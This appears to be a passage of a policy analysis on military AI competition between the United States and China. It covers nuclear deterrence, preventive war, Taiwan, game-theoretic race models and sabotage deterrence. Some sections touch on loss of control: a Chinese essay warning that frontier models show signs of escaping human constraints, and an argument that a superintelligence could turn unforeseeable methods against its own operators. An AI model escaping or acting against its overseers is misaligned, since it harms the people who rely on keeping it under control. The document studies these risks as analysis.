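The evidence that China is competing to adopt military AI is stronger. The Chinese government said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese officers use the term "intelligentised warfare" for fighting that uses AI in everything from drones to command.

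In CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues examined 343 AI-related Chinese military contracts from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment. The purchases included systems to track US Navy ships, identify undersea vehicles and simulate operations against Taiwan. These are narrow tools for a war with the United States, and building them does not require AGI. The contracts are six years old and exclude secret purchases, so current spending could be much higher.

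Enthusiasm for AI varies among Chinese military writers. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of their articles for CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks and untrustworthy AI. Chinese officers have told Scharre they have similar doubts.

### What Beijing says about losing control

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warned that AI shortens the time for decisions in military command, and that an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict. The editors repeated these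 warnings eleven days later in a shorter article on the journal's website, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and Qing Yuan did not call for AI development to slow down. In July, Zhong Yan (钟言) had treated loss of control as a real risk in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) but firmly rejected giving up AI. Zhong blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on America's lack of attention to safety, so such warnings also serve as criticism of a rival.

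The Chinese government plans to act on some of these concerns. On 3 November its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen later that month and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail.

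None of these statements requires the Chinese military to give anything up, and a safety law for companies might not apply to it. A government can also fear losing control and race anyway, as some American officials would. Still, the statements make it harder to portray China as a rival that ignores the danger. Overall, the evidence suggests that China is competing to adopt AI and that its companies are competing for customers, but it does not show that the government is racing to AGI. An order to stop releasing model weights, or a decision to pool the country's best chips and researchers in a secret project, would be better evidence of such a race.

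### How long a lead would last

Several analysts expect any lead in AI to be short. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage could quickly erase it, and IAPS doubts that American companies could stop China from tracking their technical progress. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would stop stealing trade secrets from American companies, but Toner told Wiblin that by most accounts the theft resumed within months. Chinese companies can also learn from published research and train their models on the outputs of American models.

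If a developer keeps a model private, outsiders cannot copy it by training on its outputs. Anyone who stole the model would still need chips to run it, and China has far fewer chips than the United States.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early leads that bring temporary gains from those that reinforce themselves. An AI lead could reinforce itself by speeding up AI research. If AI made research ten times as fast, a country's three-month lead would amount to 30 months of progress at today's pace. Its rival would fall further behind until it, too, had automated its research. Today's small gap is therefore weak evidence of how large the gap would be during an intelligence explosion.

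### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

Whoever leads in AI would have to avoid or survive nuclear retaliation to dominate a nuclear power. Jim Mitre of RAND told US senators in 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). James Fearon considers what such a weapon would have to do and how a rival could respond in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues.

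| Proposed route | What the attacker would need | Possible countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden weapons | To destroy all submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same time | Decoys, more launchers, or submarines in lakes that enemy ships cannot reach |
| Missile defence | To stop nearly every warhead | Missiles that change course unpredictably, undersea drones, or smuggled bombs |
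| Cyberattack | To disable weapons or the command system before the rival can fire | Stricter air gaps, and printed code tables that only sender and receiver hold |
| Faster weapons research | To design, build and learn to use much better weapons | A threat to use nuclear weapons against an invader, however well armed |

Fearon's argument rests on the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. That danger would remain even if AGI made the American economy ten times larger.

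A disarming first strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Suppose the attacker has to destroy 200 hidden weapons and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is about 13%. At 99.9% each, it rises to 82%, which leaves almost a one in five chance that at least one survives. Fearon also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that decoys could make it impossible for any computer to reliably locate the weapons by combining sensor readings.

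A cyberattack on nuclear command would probably have only temporary effects, so the attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons or overthrow its government before it recovered. New weapons would also take time to build and adopt.

Fearon makes a good case that a careful nuclear power could preserve its deterrent, but some nuclear powers might not adapt in time. Building more launchers takes years, and a rival could be vulnerable if AGI arrived sooner. Some countermeasures would also preserve deterrence only by raising the risk of accidental nuclear war. Fearon suggests that a threatened state might hide bombs in its enemy's cities or program missiles that need no contact after launch.

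### Routes nobody can foresee

Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might find a way no person has imagined to disarm a nuclear power, and that people asking whether it could do so might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone points out that air gaps would protect nuclear command, someone else can imagine an AGI that brainwashes the officers. He argues that policymakers can do little with a threat that has no limits, and that the only rational response would be to destroy all work on AGI, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

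This answer is stronger against some of Fearon's claims than others. He is right that even a superintelligence could not predict an attack route chosen by a private coin toss. His confidence in air gaps is easier to doubt, since Stuxnet crossed them without advanced AI. But unforeseen discoveries could also help defenders, for example by making submarines quieter. Surprises are possible, which is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility of a decisive lead, but this does not show that one is likely.

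The possibility that an AI system could defeat a nuclear power by methods no human can foresee is a poor reason to race, because the system could use similar methods against its own operators. Arguments for racing that rely more heavily on such powers therefore imply a greater danger to the winner.

### Preventive war

A lead can cause a war even if it would never have been decisive. A state that expects a rival to dominate it later may prefer to fight while it still can. In a simple model, its leaders attack if

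C < s × q × L

where C is the cost of the war, L the cost of being dominated, q the chance that the rival will dominate them if they do nothing, and s the chance that attacking prevents it. If they put q at 20% and s at 50%, they would accept a war only if it cost less than a tenth as much as being dominated. A nuclear war would cost far more than that. If they put both chances at 90%, they would accept a war that cost up to 81% as much.

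In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and judged the probability of such a war low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A likely reason is that a state with AGI knows the technology works and may expect it to blunt retaliation. If so, the United States could become more tempted to attack after winning the race.

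A preventive attack faces practical obstacles. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would also rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. These objections apply less to sabotage and cyberattacks, which are cheaper. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller notes that secret attacks are also harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

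Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make war less likely. Clear signs that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion could change leaders' minds. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a government might do so again to avoid domination.

As Weisiger warned, exaggerated beliefs about AI can be dangerous in themselves. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a major advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Politicians who say the winner of the AI race wins everything may therefore make an attack more likely, whether or not they are right.

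### A war over Taiwan

Military planners more often worry about losing a regional war, especially one over Taiwan, and neither side would need AGI to win it. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had ordered China's forces to be ready to invade by 2027, although this did not mean he had decided to invade. *The First Battle of the Next War*, published by CSIS that year, reported 24 runs of a war game about a Chinese invasion. Taiwan held out in most of them, but the United States and its allies typically lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The game did not include AGI, and its results depended heavily on missile stocks and on whether American forces could use bases in Japan.

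Ordinary improvements in AI could still affect such a war. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the first days of an attack on Taiwan. He proposes making those forces harder to find by relying more on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory. An invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would be exposed, but if China used the technology first, it might win before the defenders adapted.

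Winning the battles would not make the United States safe either. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid and may prevail if it cares more about the outcome. China may well care more about Taiwan than the United States does. The better American AI performed in a war over Taiwan, the sooner China might have to choose between defeat and nuclear threats.

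Losing a war over Taiwan would be terrible for its people and would weaken the United States throughout Asia. But American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack on the United States itself, so the defeat would not put the country under permanent Chinese rule. The case for rushing AI into plans for defending Taiwan therefore has to rest on the harm a regional defeat would do, not on the prospect of permanent domination.

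The two contests are connected, however, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. A country that raced to AGI to avoid being dominated could end up in the regional war its planners already feared.

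## Weighing fast adoption against falling behind

Faster adoption of military AI could make a government less likely to lose a war over Taiwan but more likely to suffer a catastrophe with its own AI, such as losing control of it. To decide how fast to adopt it, the government has to estimate how much speed changes each probability and how bad each outcome would be.

### A break-even rule

Fast adoption is better than slow adoption only if

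fall in the chance of defeat × cost of defeat > rise in the chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe

Suppose, for illustration, that a cautious military has a 15% chance of losing a major war and a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe through its AI, and that fast adoption changes these to 5% and 3%. Fast adoption then lowers the risk of defeat by 10 percentage points and raises the risk of catastrophe by 2, so it is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be less than five times as bad as defeat.

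The rival may speed up too. Fast adoption then brings less advantage and more danger, because two hastily automated forces face each other. If, for example, it lowers the chance of defeat by only 2 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 4, moving fast is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be less than half as bad as defeat. Someone could believe that only if they thought defeat meant something like permanent tyranny.

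How much added risk of catastrophe is justified therefore depends on the kind of defeat being considered. If losing a regional war would be a hundredth as bad as a catastrophe, a fall of 10 percentage points in the chance of defeat justifies a rise of no more than 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe. If defeat means permanent domination, and that would be half as bad as a catastrophe, the same fall justifies a rise of up to 5 points. It is a mistake to combine the probability of losing a regional war with the severity of permanent domination.

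Fast adoption may also affect either risk in the opposite direction. Unreliable AI could cause a country to lose a war, and a stronger military could deter a war that would have turned nuclear. The rule still works if the fall in one risk or the rise in the other turns out to be negative.

Nobody knows these probabilities well. If the chance of defeat could fall by 2 to 10 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe could rise by 0.5 to 4, the break-even ratio could range from 0.5 to 20. The rule is more useful for comparing policies than for deciding whether to hurry. For example, a precaution that halves the added risk of catastrophe without changing the military advantage doubles the ratio.

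### Which game the rivals are playing

A single adjusted estimate isn't enough to account for the rival's response, because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing to AGI. In each cell of the table, the first score is country A's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
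| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 instead of the 3 they would get if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the scores in three steps. The last row below is an additional case with invented scores.

| Assumption | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Resulting game |
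|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline case |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| A mutual race is worse than losing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Chicken |

Making a mutual race more dangerous is not enough by itself to stop it. In the second row, both countries still race and end up worse off than before. In the third row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing still does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back and better against one that races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the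 fourth row, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could reduce the risks of AI and of war.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but each is tempted to settle for a rabbit in case the other does. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. With the scores in the table, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their scores means much, so the exact fraction does not matter. Each country needs assurance that the other will hold back, for example from inspections, and once it has that, it gains nothing by cheating.

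Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination. If so, the best response to a rival that is certain to race is to hold back. This makes the race a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each government has a reason to look as if it will never give way, for instance by vowing to win at any cost. If both do this, they may both end up racing and risking extinction. A way for leaders to back down without humiliation would help more here than inspections.

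Two countries can be in several of these games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. One of its prisoner's dilemmas concerns autonomous strike drones. If both rivals accept a verifiable limit, they keep rough parity, but if one accelerates alone, it gains a decisive edge in the air. The same two countries could be in a stag hunt over AI in nuclear command.

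*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post, works out how dangerous AI has to be for the game to change. Let W be the benefit of winning with the AI under control, D the harm if the winner loses control, and q the chance of that. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. A country that builds it alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once

q > W / (W + D)

Above the tipping point, a country that trusts its rival to hold back would rather hold back too. The tipping point is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if losing control is just as bad as winning is good.

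The harm from losing to the rival does not appear in the formula, but it affects how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. In the post's model, if q is 20%, D is nine times W, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back as long as the chance that its rival will race is below about 56%. If losing is five times as bad, the limit falls to about 29%. Two governments could therefore agree that both should stop and still race, because each fears being the only one to stop.

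### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of how competition erodes safety. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

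If nobody knows how capable any team is, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. These are the chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Everybody knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

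When everybody knows who is ahead, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, again capped at 1. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a longer lead leaves more room for safety. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, without requiring anyone to outpace a rival.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, compare two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The first gets A and the second gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the normal speed while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost c for the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

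(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and x is 30%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, which is worth 12 (0.2 × 60). If c is below 12, both countries accelerate. If c is higher, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. This is the same break-even rule, with losing first place counted as the defeat.

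Abraham and colleagues may make restraint look harder than it is, because they assume that one accelerating country creates all the added danger and a second adds none. In their model, a country whose rival is accelerating always does better by accelerating too. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. If the second racer added enough danger, its best response would be to hold back.

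In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Restraint can last if both countries value the benefits of steady progress in the meantime and each would respond to a breach by accelerating permanently. This threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain to punish a breach. That is a reason to negotiate early rather than follow Aschenbrenner's advice to wait until the United States is clearly winning.

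Countries may not start level, and the gap between them affects their incentive to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They find that two countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, as the United States and China may be. A smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier to sustain, so restraint is more realistic if Fearon is right that AGI would not defeat nuclear deterrence. In one of the paper's four cases, however, the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

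In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible only when the best AI exceeds what safety research can handle. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, keeping pace with safety research is also stable, and at high risk it is the only stable outcome.

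Suppose profits grow by 40% a year when both companies race and by 20% a year when both keep to the pace of safety research. Both do better at the slower pace if racing brings an effective disaster rate of more than 20% a year. That threshold is very high, partly because these companies care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about harm to others. They think their results may apply to the United States and China.

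Openness could make a race more or less dangerous, depending on whether rivals can respond to what they see. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. In this older model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot make a deal, so they use the information only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. When rivals can respond, openness lets each punish the other for breaking an agreement. Publishing test scores could therefore help to enforce an agreement, but could do harm without one.

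All of these models describe the race to build AI. Adopting it is different because a military that fields a faulty system is usually the first to suffer, as when its aircraft get shot down or its supplies go astray. This gives it a selfish reason to be careful, which the models leave out. That reason is weaker for a flash war or a lasting loss of control, where much of the harm falls on other countries.

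### Separate decisions for separate jobs

A military can adopt AI at different speeds for different jobs. The right speed for each depends on whether people can check the AI's work, whether they can undo its mistakes, and what they lose by waiting.

| Job | Can people check it? | Can they undo a mistake? | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Yes, against records of cargo and flights | Usually, by rerouting supplies | Slower and costlier operations |
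| Intelligence summaries | Yes, if they have the original reports | Only until someone acts on the summary | Officers miss warnings among too many reports |
| Cyber defence | Often, but only afterwards | Often, by restoring systems, though not stolen secrets | A great deal, since attacks can take seconds |
| Targeting | Partly, with a second source and enough time | No, once a weapon hits | Little for a planned strike, a ship for missile defence |
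| Crisis advice | Hardly, since nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out | Rarely, once the rival has reacted | Usually little, since leaders often have hours or days |
| Nuclear launch | Not in the time available | Never | Little, if enough weapons can survive a first strike |

Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days is reasonable for cargo scheduling but would be reckless for nuclear launch, which many governments have promised to keep under human control anyway. A state with few, vulnerable launchers could lose them while waiting for a human decision, but it would do better to make them harder to destroy than to automate the launch.

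In cyber defence, a military needs to act quickly, but it can limit what an AI does without approval. It could let the AI disconnect an infected computer on its own, since this may cause some inconvenience but little more. It could require a person to approve any attack on the network from which the intrusion seemed to come, because such an attack may start a conflict with the wrong country.

The false report about the Chinese ship shows that a task can be dangerous even if it sounds routine. The analyst was only summarising a manifest, but American forces prepared to act on the result. A sensible rule would classify each use of AI by the most serious action that could follow from it. An intelligence summary that could lead to forces boarding a ship would then need confirmation from a second source, just as a target does.

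Separating the jobs can also change the result of the break-even rule. In the first example, fast adoption lowered the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points and raised the chance of catastrophe by 2. Suppose logistics, intelligence summaries and cyber defence account for 7 of the 10 points and only 0.3 of the 2. The other three jobs then lower the chance of defeat by 3 points and raise the chance of catastrophe by 1.7. A government that thinks catastrophe would be four times as bad as defeat would choose fast adoption for all six jobs if it judged them together, because the break-even ratio is 5. But the ratio for the other three jobs alone is only about 1.8, so the government would do better to adopt AI quickly only for the first three.

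### Precautions a military can take alone

A military can introduce an AI early but widen its authority in steps. At first the AI makes recommendations that nobody acts on, and the staff compare them with their own decisions and with what happened. Testing it this way lowers the risk of catastrophe. It also lowers the risk of defeat, because an AI that picks the wrong targets wastes missiles.

An enemy could move ahead while a military tests its AI, but for some jobs testing would not take long. To be 95% confident that an AI makes fewer than one error in 1,000, a military needs about 3,000 trials without an error. At the rate of strikes in the war with Iran, it would have enough targets for those trials in about nine days, although someone would also have to establish which targets were right. No country has 3,000 crises with a nuclear rival, so an AI that gives crisis advice could never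 pass such a test and should remain an adviser however well it does in exercises.

A military that preserves human skills can fall back on them if its AI fails or is disabled by an enemy. The US Naval Academy, for instance, had dropped its requirement to learn navigation by the stars but brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with GPS. A headquarters could have its officers write some plans without AI.

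This uses up the staff time that AI was meant to save, but a headquarters does not have to duplicate every plan. If a second plan takes twenty officer-days, writing one for a random tenth of operations takes an average of two officer-days per operation. The officers stay in practice, and the comparison shows whether the AI is still better than they are. The headquarters would also have to use the officers' plan occasionally, since officers who know that nobody will use their plans may stop taking the work seriously.

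A government can also make itself less vulnerable to a rival that gets ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Under the break-even rule, this reduces what a country loses by waiting. Governments cannot prepare for a weapon that nobody has imagined, but dispersed forces, spare communications and air-gapped command systems would help against many kinds of attack.

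### Precautions that need the rival's help

Hotlines let leaders explain an incident before it escalates, but fighting between automated forces could escalate too quickly for leaders to use them, as Brundage fears. Circuit breakers could give leaders time to use the hotline. After an unexpected exchange of fire, for example, drones might automatically break contact and wait for a human order.

A circuit breaker that pauses a force's attacks could still allow defensive fire, so that ships could shoot down incoming missiles but not launch strikes. This would address a commander's possible objection that pausing lets the enemy attack unopposed. A military could install a circuit breaker without any agreement, but it works much better if both sides have one and each knows what the other's forces will do when it trips.

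International rules for autonomous weapons could commit both sides to restraint, so that neither has to hold back alone. Governments have discussed such rules at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade. The talks require consensus, so any one country can block a text, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

Verification is the hardest problem for any such rules. Fujimoto and Benz compare it with a nuclear treaty under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show whether a drone needs human approval to fire, and a software update could remove that requirement after the inspectors leave.

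Rules about visible conduct avoid part of this problem. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other, and either navy could see when the other broke the rules. Two countries could agree to keep armed drones a certain distance from each other's ships, whatever software the drones run. Fujimoto and Benz also point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. But negotiations that need every government's consent move slowly, and rules about weapons may not cover the planning software that creates much of the risk.

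Slowing the development of the best AI would give safety researchers and armed forces more time with each model. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed a letter urging the US government to support tools for slowing development, and that critics fear government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. The greater worry for a military is that China would catch up during the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader waits for the follower to race until they are level, which adds no danger because the best AI does not improve in the meantime. Both then advance at the speed of safety research.

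This answers people whose first concern is catastrophe better than it answers those who think the lead itself keeps them safe. The second group would want proof that the follower will stop when it catches up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that large computing clusters are fairly easy to monitor, though better algorithms may eventually make them unnecessary. Outside evaluators would also need access to companies' unreleased models, because hidden progress makes restraint fragile.

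Sharing safety research requires less from a rival. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But methods for making AI obey could also make a rival's military AI more effective. A government could therefore share ways to detect deception by AI systems or shut them down before it shared methods that mainly make AI more useful.

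### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using threats to stop a race. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a state that tried to dominate others with AI could expect its rivals to wreck the project. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this, none has much to gain by racing. In the game tables, the threat lowers the score for racing alone, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

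The proposal is attractive when treaties look hopeless because it does not require rivals to trust each other. But each government must believe that the others regard AI beyond a certain point as intolerable and would act on that view. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the risk that a government lacks this belief to a recurring danger in nuclear crises, that someone has not received the message.

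They also expect AI projects to become harder to sabotage as companies improve their security. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them because it wrongly believed that a data centre was training a dangerous model. Military adoption makes this worse because, if the same data centres also ran an army's intelligence and planning systems, an attack meant to stop a training run could look like the start of a war.

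Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer that an unrestrained race is also dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that such a race also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which risk is greater. They expect the threat to slow AI down for a while but not to stop it, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on a few large data centres. The delay could give time for alignment research and negotiation, unless the hostility caused by the threat made negotiation impossible.

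*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. In Root's basic model of the United States and China, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other because the threat of sabotage doesn't keep the peace. Adding sudden "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others.
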